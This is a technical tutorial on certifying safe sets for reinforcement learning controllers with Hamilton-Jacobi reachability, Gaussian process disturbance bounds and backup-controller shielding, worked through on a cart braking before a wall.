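# Certifying safe sets for reinforcement learning with Hamilton-Jacobi and Pontryagin reachability methods

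## Safe sets, recoverable states and what a certificate says

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each moment the system is in a *state*, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The controller picks an *action*, the system moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward. The rule that maps states to actions is a *policy*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) defines the goal of training as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A policy can maximize this expected sum and still cause rare disasters. Adding a penalty for crashing makes them less frequent but doesn't rule them out. The policy is also usually a neural network, and it is hard to prove anything about how a neural network will behave when it controls a physical system.

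One answer is to leave the learned policy unchanged and check each action before the system takes it. The check determines whether a second, simpler controller could still bring the system to safety from wherever the action leads. If it could not, the second controller takes over. The check has to allow for *disturbances*, the inputs to the system that the controller does not choose, such as wind, friction or errors in the model. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability fixes a bounded set of disturbances and computes the states from which the system can avoid failure under any disturbance in that set. Pontryagin's maximum principle has a narrower role. It gives necessary conditions for a single trajectory to be optimal, which an analyst can use to search for the most extreme trajectories that bounded disturbances can produce under a given controller. The main alternative to a bounded set is to simulate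 many random disturbances and examine the outcomes.

### A cart in front of a wall

A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state has two components, the distance x to the wall in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. The controller chooses an acceleration u between −2 and 2 m/s², where positive values brake the cart and negative values speed it up. A disturbance w, perhaps a slope or a gust, adds an acceleration of its own, of size at most W. The equations of motion are

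x' = −v,  v' = −u + w,  |u| ≤ 2,  |w| ≤ W,

where the prime marks a rate of change over time. The cart fails if x drops below zero.

The worst disturbance pushes the cart towards the wall at full strength, w = W. Under full brakes the speed then falls at the rate 2 − W, so the cart needs v/(2 − W) seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, and it therefore stops short of the wall only if

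x ≥ v²/(2(2 − W)).

Weaker braking against the same push would lengthen the stopping distance, and a weaker push would shorten it, so the condition is necessary and sufficient for a cart moving towards the wall. At 4 m/s the cart needs 4.00 m to stop if W = 0 and 5.71 m if W = 0.6. Once W reaches 2, the disturbance can cancel the brakes, and no distance is enough.

Suppose the cart is 6 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the policy applies one action for half a second with no disturbance.

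| Action for half a second | Distance left | Speed | Stopping distance, W = 0 | Stopping distance, W = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brakes (u = 2) | 4.25 m | 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 3.21 m |
| Coasting (u = 0) | 4.00 m | 4 m/s | 4.00 m | 5.71 m |
| Full acceleration (u = −2) | 3.75 m | 5 m/s | 6.25 m | 8.93 m |

None of these actions brings the cart into contact with the wall. After accelerating, though, the cart has 3.75 m left and needs 6.25 m. Even with full brakes and no disturbance at all it will hit the wall about nine tenths of a second later, at roughly 3.2 m/s. The half second of acceleration settled the matter, and a monitor that only watched for contact would have noticed nothing. Coasting is the borderline case: it leaves exactly enough room if nothing pushes the cart, and 1.71 m too little if the check has to allow for W = 0.6. (A strict check would assume the worst push during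 the half second as well. Braking still passes, with about 4.2 m left and 3.9 m needed.)

### Definitions

The *constraint set* contains the states in which no failure has yet occurred, which for the cart means x ≥ 0. The states outside it form the failure set. The *safe set* contains the states from which some control keeps the system in the constraint set against every disturbance in the *disturbance set*, here the interval from −W to W. For the cart, these are the states with x ≥ 0 in which it is standing still, moving away from the wall, or approaching the wall and meeting the stopping condition. The cart at 3.75 m, approaching at 5 m/s, is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

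Authors use the word "safe" for different sets. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls any part of the constraint set that the system can be made to stay in a "safe set", and calls the largest such part maximal. In its example of a car on a race track, the maximal safe set shrinks inward from the edge of the track as the speed rises, for the same reason that the cart needs more room at 5 m/s than at 4. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) instead uses "safe states" for the constraint set itself.

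A *backup controller* is one that engineers trust to bring the system to a resting region, where it can stay safe. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls a state *recoverable* if the backup controller, starting there, reaches the resting region within a fixed number of steps without leaving the constraint set. For a car, he suggests, the backup controller may simply slam on the brakes. A state can satisfy the constraints without being recoverable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) illustrates this with a cart that balances a pole. Two starting states both satisfy the constraints, but the backup controller returns the system to the resting region from only one of them.

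A *safety certificate*, as Wang and colleagues define it, is a function h of the state with two properties. The states where h is zero or more all lie in the constraint set, and from each of them some control keeps h at zero or more. Nagumo's theorem reduces the second property from a condition on whole trajectories to a test at single points. If h is smooth and its gradient is non-zero at the boundary, it is enough to find, at every state where h = 0, a control under which h does not decrease. If there are disturbances, h must not decrease under any of the allowed disturbances.

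The moving cart has a certificate that can be checked by hand: h = x − v²/(2(2 − W)). Its rate of change is

h' = v · ((u − w)/(2 − W) − 1).

With full braking, the fraction is (2 − w)/(2 − W), which is at least 1 for every w up to W, so h never decreases. With anything less, h decreases when w = W. Full braking is therefore the only acceptable action at the boundary of the safe set. The learned policy can choose any action while the state is inside the boundary.

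The certificate guarantees that some control can keep a cart that starts with h ≥ 0 from ever touching the wall, provided the equations of motion are right and w stays between −W and W. A learned policy that ignores the boundary may not apply that control, so it can still crash from a certified state.

### Forward from a controller, backward from failure

Full braking is the obvious backup controller for the cart and also the best possible control, so in this example the recoverable states and the safe set coincide. With a weaker backup they can differ. A backup that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s when W = 0 and 20 m when W = 0.6. A cart 10 m from the wall at that speed is well inside the safe set for W = 0.6, but this backup cannot guarantee to recover it, so a check built on it would override the learned policy much too early. *Policy Library CBF* (2026; CBF stands for control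 barrier function, a kind of certificate) makes the same observation for a point moving in a plane, where a backup that stops the point and a backup that swerves certify different states. Its method therefore tries several backups and accepts a state if any one of them works.

Forward analysis determines whether *one given* backup controller recovers. Without disturbances, a single simulation is enough. Bastani's check simulates the backup controller, accepts the state if the run reaches the resting region, and rejects it if the run leaves the constraint set or runs out of steps. With disturbances, one starting state can lead to many trajectories, so the analyst has to enclose them all in a *tube*, a sequence of sets with one for each time step. Under full brakes from 4 m/s with W = 0.6, the cart decelerates at 1.4 to 2.6 m/s² and stops after 3.08 to 5.71 m. The backup passes if the wall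 is more than 5.71 m away.

To find out whether *any* control could recover from a state, the analyst works backward from the failure set and collects every state from which some disturbance can force the system into failure, whatever the controller does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this set the effective unsafe set, and every state outside it is safe. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller steers away from failure and the disturbance steers towards it. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, the unsafe region extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

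Mitchell showed in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that forward and backward analysis both give correct answers when every free input is treated as worst-case, as it is once the backup controller is fixed. If the controller can still choose its input, only the backward tube is always correct.

Mitchell's example is a point that drifts to the right at unit speed and can steer up or down at up to unit speed. An obstacle stands 3 units ahead of the right-hand edge of the region where the point may start, so a point that starts at that edge on the centre line has 3 seconds to climb or dive. It can clear an obstacle that extends 2 units above and below the line, but not one that extends 4. Mitchell then computed a forward tube, which contains each state that can be reached from somewhere in the starting region whatever steering is chosen. With a tall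 starting region, this tube runs into the small obstacle, although the point can avoid it from every start. With a short starting region, the tube ends before the large obstacle, although some starts inevitably lead to a collision. The forward construction fails because it fixes the steering first and then looks for a starting point from which that steering reaches the given state, whereas a safety check must fix the starting point first and then look for steering that avoids the obstacle.

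Mitchell also separates the states that can reach failure at *exactly* a given time from those that can reach it at *any* time up to then. A safety analysis needs the second set. The cart's equations allow x to become negative, so if we checked only the final moment, we could pass a cart that went through the wall and came back.

Forward analysis certifies fewer states because, as Wang and colleagues note, it verifies one controller and does not look for the maximal safe set. But it can require much less computation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) says that the computation needed to find the near-maximal set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas a filter that plans ahead online needs only one feasible backup trajectory at a time.

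### Origins

The mathematics dates from the 1950s. In Moscow, Lev Pontryagin and his students worked out conditions that any optimal trajectory must satisfy. At the RAND Corporation, Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader and both move continuously. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin gave the backward computation its standard modern form in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005), and they released software for it. One of their earlier versions was ill suited to numerical work, and another turned out to be unsound for some problems. Researchers began using these methods with learning controllers in 2012, when Gillula and Tomlin trained an altitude controller on a real quadrotor helicopter (*Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*). Akametalu,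 Fisac and colleagues continued this work in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014).

### ε, δ and "probability 1"

The cart's disturbance has a hard limit, but many real disturbances are better described by a probability distribution, and some distributions have no limit. Li and Bastani point out that nobody can guarantee safety forever under an unlimited disturbance, because each step carries some chance of a push large enough to cause failure. They use a weaker property instead. A state is *ε-robustly recoverable* if, with probability at least 1 − ε over the random disturbances, the backup controller keeps the system in the constraint set for a given number of steps and leaves it in the resting region at the end.

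To test for this property, Li and Bastani simulate the backup controller many times and check whether a tube fitted to the simulated runs stays clear of failure. If a batch of simulations contains few hard pushes, the tube may be too narrow and the procedure may accept a state it should reject. The probability of that mistake is at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, at most one batch in a thousand would lead the procedure to accept a state that is not ε-robustly recoverable. The backup controller may still fail to recover from a correctly accepted state in up to one attempt in a hundred.

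Li and Bastani contrast this with earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, citing three papers from 2012, 2014 and 2017. They say that work used *thresholding*, which cuts off the disturbance distribution at a chosen level to leave a bounded set, and then verified safety for every disturbance in that set. According to Li and Bastani, the earlier approach guarantees that the state is robustly recoverable "with probability 1", whereas their own method has an additional error δ.

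The 1 describes the check, which involves no chance because, once the disturbance set is fixed, a correct proof does not depend on which samples were drawn. If the real disturbances stay in the set throughout the recovery with probability at least 1 − ε, the proof establishes that the state is ε-robustly recoverable, with no δ to add. The ε covers disturbances outside the set, which remain possible. Suppose an engineer certifies the cart for W = 0.6 at 5.72 m and 4 m/s, and a steady push of 0.8 m/s² then arrives. The cart now slows at only 1.2 m/s², would need 6.67 m to stop, and hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumed a smaller push. If engineers estimate the bound from data, as Gillula and Tomlin did, the result again depends on chance because the estimate does.

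Li and Bastani defend their δ by noting that a failure probability of ε is present anyway, and that running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a user can make δ very small with little extra computation. Both points are fair, and they suggest that δ by itself is a weak reason to prefer verification. The methods differ more in their assumptions. Sampling needs a disturbance distribution that the engineer can draw from and believes to be accurate, while verification needs only a bound on the disturbance, though its certificate is no more certain than that bound.

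## Replacing a disturbance distribution with a bounded set

A worst-case proof requires a bounded disturbance set, but engineers usually start with measurements or a probability distribution fitted to them. In thresholding, the engineer picks a probability, say 99.7%, and keeps a bounded region that contains the disturbance with that probability. After proving safety for that region, the engineer calculates how likely the real disturbance is to stay inside it for as long as the proof requires.

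For a disturbance with one component, such as the push w on the cart, the region is an interval. For several components, it can be a box, but the disturbance stays inside the box less often than each component stays within its own limits. If six independent components each stay within their limits 99.73% of the time, all six are within them at once only 98.4% of the time.

### From one step to a whole run

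Let η be the probability that the disturbance falls outside the set in a single step, so that the coverage per step is 1 − η. The probability that it falls outside at least once in T steps is at most Tη, whether or not the steps are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the steps are independent and η is exact, the probability is 1 − (1 − η)^T. If the per-step probability depends on the state or the action, η has to be its largest value over all of them. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, define a quantity of this kind (MPC is model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and replans as it goes).

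Suppose the push on the cart follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.2 m/s², and takes a new, independent value every tenth of a second. A run of 100 steps then lasts ten seconds.

| Cut-off | W (m/s²) | η per step | Chance of an excursion in 100 steps | Stopping distance from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.4 | 4.6% | about 99% | 5.00 m |
| 3σ | 0.6 | 0.27% | about 24% | 5.71 m |
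| 4σ | 0.8 | 0.0063% | about 0.6% | 6.67 m |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 0.00006% | about 0.006% | 8.00 m |

A 3σ cut-off is poor for a whole run, even if it sounds cautious for one step. Moving to 4σ adds just under a metre to the cart's stopping distance and cuts the chance of an excursion by a factor of almost 40. Longer runs need wider sets. Over a million steps, or about 28 hours, a 5σ cut-off leaves a 44% chance of an excursion. A 6σ cut-off reduces that to 0.2%, but the cart then needs 10 m to stop. The engineer can't keep widening the set to cover more of an unbounded normal distribution, because the brakes have a limit. At 10σ, W reaches 2 and the safe set contains no state with v above zero.

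These percentages are upper bounds on the chance of a crash, and they are loose for the cart. Half the excursions push the cart away from the wall and are harmless. An excursion toward the wall may have little effect. For example, one step with w = 0.8, above the proof's bound of 0.6, leaves the cart 0.02 m/s too fast, but one later step with w = 0 slows it by 0.06 m/s more than in the proof's worst case. To hit the wall from 5.72 m, the cart would need a push of roughly 0.6 for most of the stop, which a persistent slope can supply far more easily than independent gusts can.

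The length of the run also affects the ε of the previous section. With W = 0.6, full braking from 4 m/s takes at most 29 steps, and the chance of an excursion within 29 steps is about 7.5%. The proof therefore shows that a cart 5.72 m from the wall is ε-robustly recoverable with ε = 0.075. The true ε is surely much smaller, but the proof doesn't establish that.

The assumed shape of the distribution is a more serious weakness. The engineer can estimate σ from a few dozen measurements, but the small values of η in the table depend on the far tail of the normal curve, where so small a sample has no data. If w instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same σ, pushes beyond 4σ occur about a hundred times as often. The chance of an excursion in 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 46%, but the stopping distance in the table is still 6.67 m.

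### Noise with a known limit

If the noise has a hard limit, the engineer does not need to truncate its distribution. For example, if w can take any value between −0.6 and 0.6 but none outside that range, the disturbance set is that interval and η is zero. A certificate for 5.71 m then holds with probability one however long the system runs, provided that the limit is correct.

The experiments of Li and Bastani belong here, although their method exists to handle noise without a limit. They added uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 to the velocities of a cart-pole and of moving particles. For those systems an engineer could have taken the interval itself as the disturbance set, with no ε for excursions and no δ for sampling. (Proving safety for every disturbance in that interval would still have been the hard part.)

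When the disturbance w has a known limit, choosing a smaller bound is usually not worth it. If w is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, bounding it at ±0.5 shortens the stopping distance by 38 cm, but the disturbance then falls outside the set on one step in six.

### An unknown function of the state

Much of what engineers call disturbance isn't random. If the floor under the cart is slightly uneven, the slope three metres from the wall gives the cart the same push every time it rolls over that spot, and the engineer is uncertain about the push only because nobody has measured it. In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as a fixed but unknown function d(x) of the state. They measure it by subtracting the model's predicted motion from the observed motion.

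To fill in the places between measurements they use *Gaussian process regression*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite list of points follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two points go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

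where s is the standard deviation of the function before any data arrive and ℓ, the length-scale, is the distance over which its values stay similar. After some measurements y with noise variance λ, the distribution at a point x is normal with

mean μ(x) = **k**ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y  and  variance σ(x)² = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**k**.

Here K holds the kernel values between the measured points, and **k** holds those between x and the measured points. The disturbance set at x is the band from μ(x) − mσ(x) to μ(x) + mσ(x). If the model is right, the band contains d(x) with probability 95.5% for m = 2 and 99.7% for m = 3.

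Suppose the uneven floor has s = 0.3 m/s² and ℓ = 1 m, the measurement noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the engineer has a single measurement, a push of 0.2 towards the wall at x = 5 m.

| Distance from the wall | Mean | Standard deviation | Band, m = 2 | Band, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m (measured) | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.37 | −0.10 to 0.46 |
| 4 m | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.38 to 0.60 | −0.63 to 0.85 |
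| 2 m | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.60 to 0.60 | −0.90 to 0.90 |

The measurement narrows the band sharply where the engineer took it, somewhat a metre away, and not at all near the wall. As the engineer takes more measurements, the band shrinks, so the proof has to cover a smaller range of disturbances and the safe set grows.

Converting coverage into a probability for a whole run works differently here because the function stays the same at every step, so multiplying by the number of steps is wrong. The cart meets the same excursion each time it passes a state where the band misses the function, and it meets none, however long the run, if the band contains the whole function. The relevant probability is therefore that the band contains the function at every state where the proof relies on it.

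Akametalu and colleagues prove that the band needs to contain the disturbance only on the *boundary* of the certified set, as long as the safe control acts there. A trajectory can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, where the safe control keeps the system inside for every disturbance in the band. The same paper describes how to monitor the band during operation, which a later section covers. The result is less useful for the cart on the uneven floor, because the boundary x = v²/(2(2 − W)) includes every distance from the wall, each at a different speed.

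A real cart may face both an uneven floor and random gusts, in which case the engineer can add the two intervals. If the floor's push falls outside its band anywhere with probability at most δ, and a gust exceeds its cut-off with probability at most η per step, then the probability that the total disturbance leaves the summed interval within T steps is at most δ + Tη.

### Coverage at a point and coverage everywhere

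The probabilities of 95.5% and 99.7% apply to one point at a time. For twenty points on a long floor, far enough apart that the function's values are nearly independent, the band with m = 2 covers all twenty values with probability 0.955²⁰, or about 39%. With m = 3 the probability is about 95%. Requiring the band to cover the points in between as well can only lower these probabilities. A safety proof relies on the band at every boundary point, so it needs a *uniform* bound, meaning a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the function lies within βσ(x) of μ(x) at every x simultaneously.

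Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, state the requirement in this uniform form. Their method starts from a policy that keeps the system stable near a target state, learns a model of the dynamics, and enlarges the region from which the policy is sure to reach the target. It accepts a region only if an energy-like quantity falls at every step for every model inside the band. To justify the band they use

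β = B + 4R √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where B limits the complexity of the unknown function, R limits the measurement noise, and γ, the *information capacity*, is the most that the given number of measurements could reveal about the function.

In their experiments, they set β = 2, explaining that the theoretical intervals are conservative and that this value gives high probability for each state separately, not for all states jointly. The simulated task was to balance a pendulum with a neural network policy, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. This is encouraging evidence about one pendulum, but it can't support the theorem because the experiment didn't use the theorem's band.

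The theorem in this 2017 paper holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that noise in the training data puts the band in the wrong place. Li and Bastani incorrectly include the paper among three that they credit with a guarantee "with probability 1".

### What uniform bounds assume

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, list the 2017 paper among several that fix β by hand, and they object that every guarantee resting on the theoretical β is lost. Their remedy is a β that depends on the measurements actually taken, so that nobody has to bound γ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restate it. For λ up to 1 it reads

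β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The 2021 tests used 50 generated functions and 10,000 sets of 50 noisy measurements from each. The average β was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on the kernel and on δ, and the band contained the whole function every time. If the posterior mean is zero and σ(x) is 0.2 everywhere on the cart's approach, the distance the cart needs to stop from 4 m/s increases from 5.00 m at β = 2 to 7.21 m at β = 4.45.

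Even those values may be too low, because the 2021 formula lacks the factor 1/√λ that the 2024 version has in front of the square root. The noise in the 2021 tests had standard deviation 0.5. If the regression used the matching variance, λ = 0.25, the missing factor is 2, and a β of 4.45 becomes at least 6.9. The narrower band covered every function in the tests, but a proof has to use the constant that the theorem supports.

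The bound B is harder to supply than any of this. It limits the function's norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums. The norm grows with the function's height and wiggliness. On the uneven floor, a single bump with the kernel's shape and a height of 0.3 m/s² has norm 1, but few engineers could name the norm of a real floor. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* covers algorithms that tune a system without ever trying an unsafe setting, and it describes such a bound as very difficult to obtain from reasonable prior knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that no known method derives the bound from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that a wrong value led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments.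 *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm.

The function must also belong to the space. For the squared exponential kernel, the space contains only analytic functions, and an analytic function that is zero along any stretch is zero everywhere. A floor that is level for five metres and then rises into a ramp is therefore outside the space, whatever B the engineer picks.

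A wrong length-scale can do similar damage. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe generated functions with length-scale 0.2 and ran the regression with 0.5, which assumes smoother functions. For 12 of the 50 functions, the band failed more often than the guarantee allows at δ = 0.001. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the assumed one 0.2, the band never failed, so it is safer to assume a function rougher than the real one. They also derive a band that tolerates a wrong kernel. It contained every function, but its average width was about 95 in a test where the noise had standard deviation 0.5. When they built the test functions in the usual way, as sums of kernel copies, the wrong length-scale produced no excess failures, so validating a band on synthetic data of this kind can miss the problem.

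These results are also relevant to the bands of Akametalu and colleagues, who choose the length-scales that best fit the data. The theorems assume the kernel is given and correct, so they don't directly cover a kernel fitted this way.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) avoid the norm condition in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*. They lay a grid of M points over the region, divide the allowed error δ among the points, and use limits on how fast the functions involved can change to extend the result to the gaps. The factor in front of σ(x) is √(2 ln(M/δ)), and a small extra term allows for the gaps. For ten metres of floor, a grid spacing of 1 cm and δ = 0.01, the factor is 4.8. A spacing of 1 mm raises it only to 5.3, because M enters through a logarithm. In place of the norm condition, they assume that the unknown function is a random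 draw from the Gaussian process in use. This admits many more functions, but δ then partly reflects prior belief. A particular floor is not a random draw, so the guarantee for it is only as reliable as the prior. The follow-up, *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), adds a method for setting the kernel's parameters from prior knowledge and demonstrates how much the choice of parameters matters.

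If the measurement noise has a hard limit, the band needs no δ. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes such bands by optimization. In one test with high noise and measurements on a grid, the optimized band had an average width of 20, compared with 1,090 for a Gaussian process band. Doubling the assumed norm bound doubled the width of the Gaussian process band but widened the optimized one by only a fifth, so an engineer who can guarantee a noise limit can choose a very cautious norm bound without widening the optimized band much. Doubling the assumed noise limit widened the optimized band by about four fifths.

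Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, bound the *expected* highest and lowest values over unseen inputs. A bound on an expected value does not by itself give coverage at a chosen probability, so a safety proof would need a further step.

Learned bands can be worth using despite their drawbacks. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe applied theirs to a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction force. The engineer's original disturbance set allowed any force between −7 and 7. After 100 accurate measurements, a band with δ = 0.001 gave the controller a much larger region to work in, and the existing safety proof still applied with probability 99.9%.

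### What finite data cannot settle

Each of these bounds adds an assumption to the data. Zanon and Gros argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. They consider an engineer's estimate of the set of all next states that could follow a given state and action. The estimate is safe if it contains every such state. They argue that after finitely many samples, the probability that the estimate is safe can't be 1 unless the estimate is the whole state space or the engineer assumes something more about the process. Even if every sample lies in a bounded set, the process may occasionally leave that set and just not have done so yet.

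Suppose an engineer fixes W = 0.8 for the cart in advance, then records 1,000 independent pushes, all within the bound. If the true η were above 0.3%, the chance of recording no excursions would be less than 5%, so the data make a larger η implausible. But an η of 0.3% still allows a 26% chance of at least one excursion in 100 steps. To support the table's figure of 0.0063% in the same way, the engineer would need about 47,000 recordings without an excursion. The table derives that figure from σ alone by assuming a normal distribution, which determines the tail probability.

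In practice, Zanon and Gros require the set to contain every transition recorded so far, and let the learner reshape it to improve performance as long as it still does. They predict with a linear model and treat any nonlinearity as disturbance, which keeps the computation manageable but makes the set larger than the noise alone would require. They suggest that restricting the class of possible processes might overcome the limitation, but leave this to future research.

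For a fixed function, simple restrictions are enough to guarantee a bound from finitely many readings. Suppose the engineer knows that the floor's push changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre and that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.05 m/s². Eleven readings, taken one metre apart, then determine the push to within 0.1 m/s² over ten metres of floor. If every reading lies between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², W = 0.4 is certain to bound the push, and the cart can stop from 4 m/s in 5.00 m. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* builds an algorithm on a similar limit on the rate of change, since engineers can often judge how fast a physical quantity changes even when they can't state its norm. The bound is certain only if both limits hold. If two neighbouring readings differ by more than 0.2 m/s², at least one of the limits must be wrong, but no finite number of readings can prove that both are right.

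## Computing the safe set from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

After choosing a disturbance set, the engineer computes the safe set. A stopping-distance formula was enough for the cart, but most systems have no such formula, so the engineer solves a partial differential equation instead. Its solution gives, for every state, how close to failure the worst disturbance can bring the system under the best possible control.

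### The worst margin

Let z be the whole state, which is (x, v) for the cart. The *signed distance* κ(z) is the distance from z to the failure set if z lies in the constraint set, and minus the distance to the constraint set if it doesn't. For the cart, κ is x. The smallest value of κ along a trajectory is the margin by which that trajectory avoids failure, and a negative value means it fails.

The value function V(z, t) is the smallest margin between time t and a final time T when the control works to enlarge it and the disturbance works to reduce it:

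V(z, t) = inf over δ of sup over u of min { κ(z(s)) : t ≤ s ≤ T }.

Here u is the control over the whole period, and δ is a rule that determines the disturbance from the control. Sup and inf can be read here as maximum and minimum. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more. For the cart, V is in metres. A value of 0.29 means the cart stops at least 29 cm short of the wall, and −2.5 means it would end up 2.5 m beyond the wall if nothing stopped it.

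Papers differ on which sign of the value function V means safe. Ganai and colleagues use a function that is positive at failure states and zero everywhere else, so the control minimizes, the disturbance maximizes, and a positive V means danger. Every safe state then has value zero, so V does not measure how much margin is left. It helps to check which sign means safe and whether the control maximizes or minimizes before reusing a formula.

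### What the disturbance may depend on

The rule δ is *non-anticipative*, meaning that it can use the controller's past and present actions but not its future ones. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, because it can depend on the current control, while the controller has to act first. Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption, even though real disturbances such as wind don't react to the controller, by pointing out that the guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever control is chosen.

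Mitchell and colleagues note that the assumption is cautious because the value under non-anticipative rules is never higher than the value when both sides react only to the current state. The two values are often equal. The CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the disturbance gains no advantage from responding to the control when the two enter the dynamics as separate terms, as in the cart's v' = −u + w. It would gain one if the pedal had only two positions, u = 2 and u = −2, and a fault could reverse the pedal's effect at any moment. The cart would then always speed up if the fault could respond to the pedal, but always brake if the pedal could respond to the fault.

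The disturbance can also jump from one value to another at any time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that allowing such jumps may be far too pessimistic for a quantity that is unknown but constant, such as a vehicle's mass. Allowing them makes no difference for the cart, because the worst push on it is constant.

### One step of dynamic programming

The equation follows from comparing two horizons that differ by a very short time h. Assume that the dynamics f and the constraint set don't change over time, and write V(z, τ) for the value when τ = T − t seconds remain. With τ + h seconds remaining, the state first moves from z to z′ = z + h f(z, u, w), and then τ seconds are left. The worst margin is either the margin now or the worst margin from z′ onward:

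V(z, τ + h) = min { κ(z), max over u of min over w of V(z′, τ) }.

Replacing κ(z) with V(z, τ) doesn't change the result. The replacement can't raise the right-hand side, because V(z, τ) is never larger than κ(z), and it can't lower the right-hand side below the left-hand side, because a longer horizon never improves the worst margin.

For small h, V(z′, τ) is approximately V(z, τ) + h ∇V·f(z, u, w), where ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V in each state variable. Subtracting V(z, τ) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink gives the rate at which V changes as the horizon lengthens. Since τ falls as t rises, the sign flips in terms of t:

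∂V/∂t = −min { 0, max over u of min over w of ∇V·f(z, u, w) },  V(z, T) = κ(z).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for the safe set, in the form that *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* uses. The expression after the zero is the *Hamiltonian* H, the rate at which V changes along the trajectory when the control maximizes that rate and the disturbance minimizes it. If H is negative, the disturbance can reduce the margin, so V decreases as the horizon grows. Otherwise, the controller can hold the margin, and V stays the same.

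Mitchell and colleagues derive the zero differently, by also letting the disturbance freeze the system. If the cart goes through the wall, the disturbance can hold it there until the final time, so coming back can't erase the failure. They prove that the modified system visits only states that the original system also visits, so freezing never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the equation as

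min { κ − V, ∂V/∂t + H } = 0,

which is what the derivation gives if κ(z) stays in place. When the constraint set is fixed, both forms have the same solution. Moving obstacles require the second form, because κ then depends on time and freezing the system doesn't stop the obstacle.

### The cart by hand

For a cart moving towards the wall, the certificate from the first section is x − v²/(2(2 − W)), and its rate of change is v · ((u − w)/(2 − W) − 1). If the certificate is the value function for a long horizon, this rate is ∇V·f, and the Hamiltonian should be zero. With the best control, u = 2, and the worst disturbance, w = W, the fraction equals 1, so the rate is zero. When the cart is standing still or moving away, V = x and H = −v, which is zero or more, so V doesn't change there either.

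V falls as v rises, so the gradient gives full braking as the safe control. When the cart moves away from the wall, the slope of V in v is zero and all controls are equally good. The gradient also gives a control when the state is outside the safe set. The cart in the first section that cannot stop in time is 3.75 m from the wall at 5 m/s with W = 0. Its V is −2.5, and full braking still minimizes the overrun.

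With τ seconds to go and v above zero, the value V is x − vτ + (2 − W)τ²/2 until τ reaches v/(2 − W), when the cart has stopped and V stops changing. Take W = 0.6 and a cart 5.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s. For a two-second horizon V is 0.30, so the cart can avoid the wall for that long. For horizons of 2.86 seconds or more V stays at −0.21, so the state is unsafe. An engineer who wants a guarantee without a time limit therefore has to continue the computation until V stops changing. If W = 2, V never stops changing for a cart moving towards the wall.

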